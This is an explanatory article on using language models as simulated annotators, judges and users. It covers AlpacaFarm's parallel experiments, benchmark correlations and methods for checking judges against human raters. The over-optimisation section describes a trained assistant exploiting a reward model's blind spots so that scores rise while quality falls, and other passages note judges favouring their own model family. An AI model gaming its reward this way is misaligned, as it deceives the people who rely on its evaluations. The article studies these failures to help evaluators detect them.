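# Simulated Human Feedback: What It Can Show About a Language Model, and When People Must Test It Before Release

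## What simulated human feedback is and what it stands in for

Simulated human feedback is any judgement or behaviour that a language model supplies in place of a person. Chatbot developers need people to say which of two answers is better, to grade finished models, and to try them out in conversation. People are slow and expensive, so since GPT-4's release in 2023 developers have often given these jobs to another language model. How well that works depends a good deal on which job the model takes over.

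### How a model learns from people's preferences

After its first round of training, a language model continues the text it is given. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, then train it on comparisons between answers. They use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

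A rater sees an instruction and two answers and marks the better one. Some forms offer a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training. The answer recorded as better may still be wrong. If both answers get a date wrong, for example, the rater may pick the clearer one.

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes an instruction and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the usual formulation the gap between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first:

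P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and if one scores one point higher, its predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new instructions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards the kind of answer that scores high. The best-known algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. (Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the pairs directly.) No person reads the answers at this stage. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for such experiments, sets aside 10,000 instructions for comparisons and another 20,000 without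 labels for steps like this one. The assistant learns about quality here from the comparisons, so it also learns their quirks. In AlpacaFarm, the raters liked longer answers, and the trained models wrote longer ones.

### Where a model can replace the person

A *simulated annotator* is a model that takes the place of a human rater, picking the better of two answers to produce training data. Suppose someone asks for help with their handwriting. One answer lays out a week of exercises, and the other offers two encouraging sentences. The annotator reads both and picks the first, and the developer stores that choice as one more comparison. Dubois and colleagues built 13 such annotators from different models and prompts. For training, they flipped a quarter of the choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of real raters. Anthropic's method for its Claude models, Constitutional AI, adds a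 written principle to the question, such as one about truthfulness. The annotator then has to pick the answer that is both better and closer to that principle, as Lambert describes.

An *LLM judge* makes the same sort of comparison, or gives a grade, once there is a model to evaluate. A developer might take 500 customer questions, collect answers from the old version and the new one, and have the judge pick a winner for each. The same model with the same prompt could serve as both annotator and judge, but the annotator's mistakes affect the weights of the model in training, while the judge's affect what people think of that model.

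A *simulated user* writes the person's half of a conversation. If the system under test handles returns for a shop, the simulated user might get a short brief (two lamps ordered, one arrived broken, order number lost) and type messages as that customer until the refund goes through or the conversation fails. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests of agents, systems that act through tools, increasingly depend on simulated users. A common example is τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Developers sometimes also ask the simulated customer to judge the service, so one model both plays the customer and judges the service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes this overlap.

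### Win rate, agreement rate and rank correlation

Nearly every argument about simulated feedback relies on one of these numbers, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose four models, A to D, and a fixed reference model all answer the same ten instructions. For each instruction, a panel of people and an LLM judge each compare every model's answer with the reference answer and pick the better one.

| Model | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge | Rank, people | Rank, judge |
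|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 30% | 40% | 4 | 4 |

The **win rate** is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer beats the reference answer. People preferred model A's answer to the reference on seven out of ten instructions, so A's win rate is 70%. Models A and B have each been compared only with the reference, not directly with each other.

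The **agreement rate** is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Two raters can have the same win rate for a model, as the people and the judge do for model A, and still disagree on individual items. Suppose people preferred A on instructions 1 to 7, and the judge preferred A on 1 to 5, 8 and 9. They gave the same verdict on only six of the ten instructions (1 to 5, and 10, where both chose the reference), so the agreement rate is 60%. Two raters who each picked A at random seven times in ten would agree 58% of the time.

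People disagree with each other, so 100% agreement with human judgments is also the wrong standard for simulated feedback. In the human data behind *AlpacaEval*, an automatic test of chatbots, a single crowdworker matched the majority of three others on 65.7% of items.

**Rank correlation** compares two orderings of the same models. Spearman's version is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here B and C each moved one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that added twenty points to every model's win rate would still get 0.8.

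It is also easy to score well by luck when there are few models. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those score 0.8 or better, so a random guess has a one in six chance of scoring that high. *AlpacaEval*'s maintainers give a similar caution about the correlation they report between their judges and people, which is based on nine models.

### Why developers simulate

The first reason to simulate human feedback is that it costs less. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while a verdict from a capable model costs less than a cent. *AlpacaEval*'s maintainers measured a smaller gap, with 1,000 comparisons costing $300 from crowdworkers paid $21 an hour and $13.60 from a GPT-4 judge. Either way, the difference determines who can do the research, because a university group can afford thousands of model verdicts a week,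 but few could afford as many from people.

Simulated feedback is also faster. Those 1,000 comparisons took a crowdworker around ten hours and the GPT-4 judge 24 minutes. In practice the human delay is longer, because a developer also has to find the people, write their instructions and discard the early work. Lambert's example of a *small* contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks, costs about $500,000 and delivers in weekly batches, with more of the early batches likely to be discarded. If the developer finds a flaw in the rating instructions in week five, little of the contract is left for collecting new ratings. With a simulated annotator, the developer can rewrite the prompt and relabel everything.

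Simulation also lets researchers compare two training methods while holding everything else fixed, including the annotators, instructions and reference model. Human raters get tired, learn the task and are replaced, so two experiments a month apart differ in more than the researcher intended. Researchers can also vary a simulated annotator in ways they can't vary a person. Dubois and colleagues turned the random flipping on and off to see how noisy raters affect training.

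Simulated feedback is repeatable, but less so than people tend to claim. The standard way to make a model judge repeatable is to fix it to one version and set its temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran judges set up this way ten times over the same items. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of about 5% on individual verdicts. Its overall ranking of ten models mostly held, though some in the middle swapped places, and another judge flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts on one of the benchmarks. All four judges ran on a single cloud platform, so the figures may differ elsewhere. A test that depends on a company's model can also be repeated only while the company keeps that model running, and the platform withdrew an older Gemini version that Ayyagari had planned to compare.

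A verdict can be repeatable and still be wrong. Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human preferences are noisy with little bias, and model preferences have little noise and more bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it does not reduce bias. The rule is a practitioner's summary, and it somewhat understates human bias. When the lengths of two answers clearly differed, *AlpacaEval*'s crowdworkers chose the longer one 64% of the time, only slightly less often than its GPT-4 judge, at 68%. Still, leading laboratories continue to pay for human preferences and, by Lambert's account, regard them as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know how much human data goes into the latest models.

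### Research use and the decision to release

Whether a given amount of error is acceptable depends on what the error costs, who pays, and whether anyone can undo it.

Dubois and colleagues give a good example of errors that do little harm. Their simulator and their human raters ranked two pairs of systems in opposite orders, which they describe as "not major mistakes". That seems right for their purpose. Most of their training runs took under two hours on one machine, so a researcher who believed the wrong ordering would lose only an afternoon or so of their own time. Their plan also gives researchers a chance to catch such errors, because after developing a method in simulation they train it on human feedback before anyone deploys the result.

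Suppose a company relies on the same kind of score to release a model that answers questions about medicines. If the judge favoured fluent answers over correct ones, patients will discover the error, though they never agreed to take part in a test. Withdrawing the model the next day will not undo a dose that somebody has already taken, and the company cannot really withdraw the model if it has published the weights for download.

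Companies as well as universities can do research in this sense. An engineer who uses a judge to narrow twelve training recipes down to three is doing research, even at the largest laboratory, provided that somebody checks the three properly. A small change to a live chatbot that reaches every user tonight is a deployment decision, however routine it feels. Some research errors still waste a lot of work, such as a wrong finding that fifty other groups build on.

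*AlpacaEval*, a benchmark that grew out of AlpacaFarm in 2023, puts 805 instructions to a model. A judge compares each answer with a reference model's answer to produce a win rate. Its maintainers recommend it as a quick, cheap proxy for human evaluation of simple instruction-following when a developer has to run many evaluations. Although they had reason to promote their simulator, they also write that it "should not replace human evaluation in high-stake decision-making", such as deciding whether to release a model.

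They give three reasons:

1. The instructions may not represent real or advanced use. They come from five older collections, and the maintainers suspect that the set makes the best commercial models look closer to the open ones than they are.
2. The judge has biases, such as favouring style over factual accuracy.
3. The test does not measure the risks that a model could cause. A small gap in win rate between ChatGPT and the best open models is therefore no evidence that the open ones are ready for the public.

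Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the public table of scores, repeats much of this next to the results, stating that the benchmark uses mostly simple instructions, does not evaluate safety, and is not a gold standard.

A better judge would fix only the second of these problems. If twenty careful people replaced the judge and were given the same 805 instructions and the same question, the instructions would still be too simple and nobody would have looked for harm. So to satisfy the warning, a company has to change what it tests as well as replace the model with human raters. The maintainers did not base their warning on an experiment, and they set no threshold at which a decision becomes "high-stake", but a developer can check each of their reasons against a particular product.

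AlpacaEval is now outdated as a benchmark. Its maintainers reported a rank correlation of 0.98 between its length-adjusted scores and Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two models' answers. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) repeated the comparison with 23 models and found a correlation of about 0.75. It used a version of the Arena ranking that corrects for style, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But it found lower correlations than originally claimed for every benchmark of this type, and AlpacaEval's was among those that fell most. The paper suggests this is probably because the newer, stronger models are harder to tell apart. Some developers still report AlpacaEval scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, includes them, but with GPT-4.1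 as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, to improve reliability and cut the cost by about 90%. Because the judge is different, these scores are not directly comparable with older ones.

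## Which claims a simulator can support

People use simulated win rates to support several kinds of claim, some of which need stronger evidence than others. This table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Claim | What the simulated evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Training method X beats method Y | Methods that win in simulation also win when developers train and test them with human feedback |
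| Model A ranks above model B | The simulator orders models as close as A and B the way people do, by more than sampling error |
| Model A reaches a given level of quality | A's simulated score is close to the score people would give it, or is off by a known amount |
| Model A works for real users | Success in simulation predicts success for the target population, on their own tasks |
| Model A is fit for release | A works for its users, and rare or serious harms are acceptably unlikely |

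A claim about a method comes first because it leaves room for a second attempt. Suppose a laboratory compares two training methods in simulation, picks the winner and retrains with it on human comparisons. Nobody will use the simulated model, so it can be mediocre, and a judge that scores every model ten points too low does no damage. (In one respect the claim is broad, since it ought to hold for other base models too.)

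To rank two models, the judge's errors have to affect both equally. If model A writes longer answers than model B and the judge overvalues length, A's score will be inflated relative to B's. For a claim about a model's level of quality, even errors that affect every model equally matter. A team that won't launch a model with a win rate below 60%, for example, needs the simulated win rate to match the one human raters would produce.

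Real users bring their own problems, ask follow-up questions and misread answers, and comparing single answers captures none of this. The decision to release also depends on rare failures, and one that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about an 8% chance of appearing in a test of 805 instructions. Simulation is more useful for finding reasons not to release. If a simulated test produces a dangerous answer about medicines, a pharmacist can read it and confirm the problem, even if the simulated patient was unrealistic.

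### AlpacaFarm's parallel experiments

AlpacaFarm is an unusually thorough test of simulated preferences, though it dates from 2023 and its models are long outdated. Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods on simulated feedback and on human feedback, then compared the results.

The researchers started with LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with good answers. The resulting model, SFT 10k (for "supervised fine-tuning"), wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers and the pool of 13 simulated annotators separately chose the better answer in each pair. Five of the 13 ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The researchers flipped a quarter of the pool's training labels by replacing half of them with coin tosses, so they only had to pay for the other half.

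They then applied several methods to each set of labels:

- **PPO** trains the assistant against a reward model, as described earlier.
- **Best-of-n** leaves the assistant unchanged, draws n answers from it and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.
- **Expert iteration** fine-tunes the assistant on answers selected in that way.
- **Binary FeedME** has no reward model and fine-tunes on the preferred answer from each pair.

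The simulated pool, now without the flips, judged the models trained in simulation, while crowdworkers judged the models trained on human feedback. Both compared each model's answers with Davinci003's on the same 805 instructions.

The human labels cost $3,000 for training and another $242 for each model evaluated. The simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000 for training and $12 per 1,000 for evaluation. Dubois and colleagues estimate that a whole experiment costs $70 and takes hours in simulation, compared with $3,150 and days with people.

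The two pipelines ranked the systems with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when counting only the systems the researchers had trained themselves. On individual pairs, the evaluation pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a held-out crowdworker agreed 66%. The comparison slightly favors the simulator because, while collecting the labels, the researchers compared each crowdworker with GPT-4 and removed one who agreed with it only about half the time. That person may well have been guessing, but GPT-4 still helped select the people who served as the standard for a pool partly made of GPT-4.

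### What the correlation of 0.98 hides

These are the ten systems for which Dubois and colleagues published both win rates. The standard errors run from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Difference (points) | Same system in both columns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | +9.2 | Yes |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | +8.5 | Yes |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | −8.3 | No |
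| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | −5.7 | No |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | −3.8 | No |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% | −1.5 | Yes |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% | −7.6 | Yes |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | −1.3 | No |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | −8.1 | Yes |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% | +4.8 | Yes |

Ten systems make 45 pairs, and 43 of them are in the same order in both columns. Many of the 43 are so easy that only a very bad judge would get them wrong. GPT-4, for example, leads the untrained LLaMA 7B by more than 60 points in each column.

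The figure of 0.94 comes from only six systems. Two of them, SFT 10k and SFT 52k (fine-tuned on the full set of 52,000 examples), did not learn from preferences. The other four did, and both pipelines ranked them in the same order: PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration, Binary FeedME. A random ordering would match one time in 24. This is evidence for a claim about methods, but much weaker evidence than "0.98" suggests. The researchers also dropped two further methods from the human test because they had done badly in development. If the simulator underrated them, the study could not have detected it.

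The two pairs that the simulator put in the wrong order are fairly weak evidence against it. In one, people preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k by 3.6 points, while the simulator preferred SFT 52k by 2.5. If the scores are independent, each gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so both gaps could be noise.

ChatGPT led PPO by 14.6 points in the simulator, about six standard errors. When people judged the two, PPO led by 2.2 points, less than one standard error. That lead is too small to show that people reversed the order, but they clearly did not see the simulator's large gap.

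Most of the explanation is that the two PPO scores belong to different models, one trained on simulated feedback and the other on human feedback. In a separate test, crowdworkers gave the best simulation-trained PPO model a win rate of 43%, roughly ten points below ChatGPT's. So people and the simulator both ranked ChatGPT above PPO models trained on the same simulated labels. Length may also have mattered, because the raters liked longer answers. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they averaged 333, while those from the PPO models trained on human feedback averaged about 500 to 680, depending on how long the models had trained.

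The table suggests that a simulator cannot reliably support claims about a level of quality. The same model, SFT 10k, answering the same instructions, scored 36.7% in simulation and 44.3% with people, a gap of about three standard errors. A developer who required a win rate of 40% would reject the model on the simulated score and accept it on the human one. Adding a fixed number of points to the simulated scores would not fix this, because the simulator overrated some systems and underrated others. It overrated GPT-4 and ChatGPT the most, and these two models powered nine of the 13 simulated annotators. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour answers from their own model, though Davinci003, the reference that every system was compared with, was also in the annotator pool.

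Newer judges are also less reliable on absolute scores than on rankings. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, re-scored 11 models with a different judge and found that the scores changed more than the main ranking. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, found that its judges ranked the test settings consistently but gave different absolute scores.

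### How over-optimisation happens

*Over-optimisation* means training so hard against an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. In preference training, the imperfect score comes from the reward model:

1. The reward model predicts most of the raters' choices correctly but has some blind spots, perhaps overrating long answers padded with headings.
2. The assistant learns to write answers that score higher. At first most of these really are better, so its win rate with people rises too.
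3. With more training, the assistant increasingly finds answers that score high *because of* the blind spots. The reward model's scores go on rising, and people start to like the answers less.

Best-of-n shows this without training the assistant. Suppose that one answer in 200 is padded nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. If the system draws 16 answers, there is an 8% chance that at least one is nonsense, which the system will then return. If it draws 1,024, the chance is over 99%. The reward model is the same in both cases, but a larger search is more likely to find its mistakes.

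Dubois and colleagues saw over-optimisation with human feedback, as win rates rose and then fell when the methods pushed the reward higher. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps. The noisy pool of simulated annotators reproduced this pattern, but with a single GPT-4 annotator using one fixed prompt, win rates kept rising. The single annotator also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, contradicting the human results. A researcher who relied on it would have trained for too long and chosen the wrong method.

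By the usual test, agreement with the human majority, the single annotator imitated a person better than the pool did, though. It agreed about 65% of the time. The pool also agreed 65% of the time before the flips, but flipping a quarter of its labels lowers that to about 58% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25).

The single annotator failed because it was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. A reward model can easily learn such regular preferences, so it makes fewer mistakes for the assistant to exploit than one trained on people's noisier labels. The same GPT-4 annotator then judged the results, and by its standards the trained models were improving.

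The researchers proposed this hypothesis and then tested it. Over-optimisation appeared when they randomly flipped some of the single GPT-4 annotator's labels, but win rates kept climbing when they used all 13 annotators without flips. Most of the effect therefore came from the flips rather than the variety of annotators.

However, they chose the flip rate with this effect in mind. They tried rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and settled on 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. The noisy pool therefore shows that a simulator can be made to reproduce the human pattern, but it did not predict that pattern. A different task or base model might need a different rate.

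### Training on simulated preferences and testing with people

Dubois and colleagues designed AlpacaFarm for choosing methods, but they also tested whether a model trained on simulated feedback would please people directly. Crowdworkers compared each of these models with Davinci003:

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT 10k, the starting point | 44% |
| PPO trained on the noisy pool | 43% |
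| PPO trained on the single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| PPO trained on human feedback | 55% |

In simulation, PPO appeared to improve on the starting model by ten points, from 36.7% to 46.8%, but people saw no improvement. When the researchers ran PPO on human feedback instead, it gained 11 points. The simulated gain correctly indicated that PPO was a good method, but it didn't mean that PPO had produced a better model.

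The paper calls this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Label noise makes the simulation more realistic but the labels worse to learn from. The noisy pool is therefore better for comparing methods, while the consistent annotator is better for training a model that people will use.

The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. If each win rate comes from the full 805 comparisons, the model trained on the single annotator's feedback leads the starting model by about two and a half standard errors and trails the model trained on human feedback by about two. The comparison also uses only one selected model for each kind of feedback, so repeating the experiment could change the numbers. Still, a developer with no budget for human labels might reasonably accept a result five points lower, provided people test the finished model.

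### Limits of the AlpacaFarm result

A method that works with simulated feedback can also work with human feedback, but it may need different settings. For example, PPO penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point, and the developer must choose how strong that penalty is. Dubois and colleagues settled on 0.002 with simulated feedback and 0.02 with human feedback. They attribute such differences to the scale of the reward model's scores. A developer who moves a winning method to human data should therefore expect to tune it again.

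The researchers fine-tuned all their models from LLaMA 7B and used simple, single-turn instructions. According to the paper, 13 crowdworkers provided the human validation. The researchers also compared their 805 instructions with 200 real ones from a public demo, and the simulated win rates on the two sets matched closely. But the simulator judged both sets, so the match supports the choice of instructions, not the simulator's accuracy as a judge. The real set also excluded toxic and unsafe questions, which anyone deciding on a release would want to include.

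Preferences are also a poor guide to truth. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model gave the unhelpful but harmless answer that the German people did. After PPO on human feedback, the model confidently described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor (he was chancellor). The version trained on simulated feedback claimed that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether their training improved factual accuracy. Similarly, across 60 rated answers in the human-rights study, people's scores for how comprehensive the reasoning was had almost no correlation with whether the model had predicted the court's decision correctly (r = 0.08). Even a simulator that reproduced those scores perfectly would be little help in deciding which answers to rely on.

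### When the judge is no stronger than the model

AlpacaFarm used GPT-4 and other commercial models to judge versions of a much weaker 7B model. Dubois and colleagues state their assumption that the judge is stronger than the model, and acknowledge that it will not hold for developers building state-of-the-art models. If a model and its judge make the same error about a drug interaction, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct, and training on that judge's preferences could reinforce the mistake. A later section explains a mathematical limit on how much human labelling such a judge can save.

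Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare judges' rankings of newer models with those from Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors to the Arena learn which models they are comparing only after they vote. Their votes are a useful human standard, though Liu and colleagues warn that the Arena's data collection is opaque and may be biased.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge 23 models, including an earlier version of GPT-4o that ranked third of the 23 in the Arena. The judge was therefore probably about as strong as the best models it was judging. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arena's, but it placed its own earlier version first, with 68.7%, ahead of the people's favourite, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 66.7%. A two-point gap on 500 instructions could be chance, but a judge that favours models from its own family would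 also produce a gap in this direction.

A correlation of 0.91 is also less impressive than it seems. IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey precise instructions such as formatting rules, reached 0.92 on the same 23 models without a judge. The models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash down to a model with two billion parameters, and across a range that wide, stronger models tend to score higher on almost any test.

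Simulators have more difficulty ranking similar models, as when a developer compares two versions of the same product. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested automatic rankings on pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs so close that the human votes could not separate them. Rankings that had correlated above 0.90 with the Arena overall were much less reliable on these pairs. The researchers also found that the judges that did best on individual comparisons did not always produce the best rankings, which fits AlpacaFarm's experience with the single GPT-4 annotator.

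The lowest figures come from Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had five open models judge every pairing of 22 recent models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and compared the resulting rankings with the Arena's. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best judge, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 0.51, so it ordered about three pairs in four the way people did. The smallest, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.33, or about two pairs in three. Guessing would get half right. On the same measure, AlpacaFarm's ranking of ten systems scores 0.91.

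The judges account for only part of that drop. The test was mostly hard technical questions, whereas Arena visitors ask whatever they like, and some of the 22 models were so closely matched that the human ranking is uncertain. But a developer choosing between two strong models faces much the same conditions, and a ranking that gets one pair in four wrong is a weak basis for that choice.

Some of the error can be avoided by choosing a better reference model. Many benchmarks compare every model with a single reference, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that this choice matters about as much as the choice of judge. Changing the reference moved the correlation with people by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The strongest model, o3, was a particularly poor reference because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 instructions, and those comparisons could not show which of the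 others was better. They recommend a reference model of middling strength for leaderboards, and direct comparison when there are only two or three candidates.

They also calculated how many instructions a comparison needs. If one model wins 55% of the cases in which the two candidates fare differently against the reference, a developer needs 617 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting its lead. Only 45% to 61% of instructions produce such a case, depending on the reference, so the test needs roughly 1,000 to 1,400 instructions, more than the benchmark's 750. If the model wins 60% of these cases, about 250 to 340 instructions are enough. Even with enough instructions, the test only shows which model *the judge* prefers, not which one people would.

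Smaller judges sometimes perform well. Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, pick the better of two answers rather than grade each answer alone, and reached a correlation of 0.93. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 judges, including GPT-OSS 20B, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But GPT-OSS 20B reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.42 when it ranked the 22 recent models, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports mixed findings from earlier work. In one study, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's. In another, a panel of small judges from different families matched people's judgments better than one large judge did.

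These newer studies all rank finished models. AlpacaFarm's central experiment applied the same training methods to simulated and human feedback, then asked people about the results. None of the newer studies repeats that experiment with a judge no stronger than the model in training. A developer with such a judge therefore can't rely on AlpacaFarm's 0.98, even for a claim about methods. They can still use simulation to eliminate weaker candidates and have people compare the rest. AlpacaFarm paid $242 for one such evaluation of 805 comparisons. At the dollar or more per comparison that Lambert estimates for 2026, the same test would cost more than $800.

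## Checking an LLM judge against human raters

To find out how far to trust an LLM judge, a developer has people rate some of the same answers. The check goes in this order:

1. Draw a random human subsample from the outputs that the judge will score. Hand-picked examples tend to be clearer than typical ones, and an older model's answers have different faults.
2. Have at least three people rate every item blind, without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's ratings or the name of the model that wrote the answer. Give them the same instructions as the judge, and show paired answers in random order.
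3. Measure how far the people agree with each other. This is the baseline.
4. Compare the judge with the people in the same way as the people with each other.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If each person picks the better of two answers correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, two people will agree on 68% of items. One person will agree with the majority of three others on 74%, because the majority is right more often than any one person. A developer who compares the judge with a majority, but compares people only in pairs, will therefore make a judge that is only as accurate as one person look six percentage points better than people.

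Step 2 can take a lot of work. For *Judge's Verdict*, NVIDIA researchers trained raters on model examples and then ran a pilot of 350 tasks. They checked every pilot rating, and raters had to reach 80% accuracy before rating the real items.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Imagine that a pharmacist and a judge each mark 100 answers about medicines as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable | Total |
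|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist: acceptable | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Pharmacist: unacceptable | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

An LLM judge can agree with human raters on 90% of answers and still miss most of the bad ones. This happens if the raters reject ten of 100 answers, and the judge approves eight of those ten and rejects two that the raters approved. A program that approved every answer would also agree with the raters 90% of the time.

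Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The pharmacist accepts 90% of answers and the judge 96%, so by chance they would both accept 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% and both reject 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 86.8%, and κ = (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) = 0.24. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that approves everything.

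Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found the same problem in real data. They used BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical English sentence with an ungrammatical one. About 20 people judged each of 348 pairs, and on 19 doubtful pairs no more than half chose the sentence that the test's makers had marked as correct. Three language models, choosing between the same sentences, agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of all pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet the models caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful pairs, while a single person caught 47%. These percentages are rough because there were only 19 such pairs, but the models' high overall agreement clearly came from the easy pairs.

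Kappa can mislead in the opposite direction, by making close agreement look poor. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three law students checked whether each step of a legal argument was present. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14, because nearly every step was present and they would have agreed almost as often by chance. A developer should therefore report the raw agreement, kappa and the share of bad answers that the judge caught. If bad answers are rare, a random sample of 100 will contain too few to estimate that share, and the developer needs to collect more of them and analyse them separately.

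### The Alternative Annotator Test

Neither number tells a developer whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure with a yes-or-no answer. It tests whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as a member of the group does. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, all rated by the same people:

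1. Set one person aside. Call her Ana.
2. For each item, work out the share of the other people whose verdict the judge matches, and the share whose verdict Ana matches.
3. Count the items on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and the items on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of items gives two rates, ρ(judge) and ρ(Ana).
4. Test whether ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(Ana) − ε. The tolerance, ε, allows for the judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
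5. Repeat this with each of the other people set aside, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge and Ana tie on 80 of 100 items, the judge does better on 8, and Ana does better on 12. Then ρ(judge) is 0.88 and ρ(Ana) is 0.92. With a tolerance of 0.2, the judge wins comfortably (t = −3.6, where anything below about −1.7 is significant before the correction). With a tolerance of 0.1, it doesn't win (t = −1.3). So a judge can be somewhat worse than the person it replaces and still pass, and how much worse depends on the tolerance the developer chooses.

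The tolerance is larger for experts because their work costs more. This is reasonable for building a research dataset but close to backwards for a release decision, since the tasks that need experts are often the ones where a mistake does the most damage. A developer deciding on a release can lower the tolerance or raise the pass threshold above one half. Calderon and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for high-stakes domains.

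The test covered six models from 2024 and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to what an LLM judge usually does. GPT-4o failed even though it matched the expert majority on 68% of items. The experts agreed with each other on only 66%, and when people disagree that often, the test rarely has enough evidence to pass any model.

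A model that passes overall can also be weak on some kinds of question. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the border was irregular.

### What AltRA-Test changes

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to rate every item, but crowdworkers often rate only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet this requirement. Their version instead requires at least three human labels per item, no matter who gave them.

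AltRA-Test measures how much agreement changes when the judge's label replaces a human one. In each round, the developer draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. The developer measures the agreement among the three labels, swaps one label on each item for the judge's, and measures the agreement again. After a few hundred rounds, the judge passes if the swap lowered agreement by less than a set margin in at least 95% of them.

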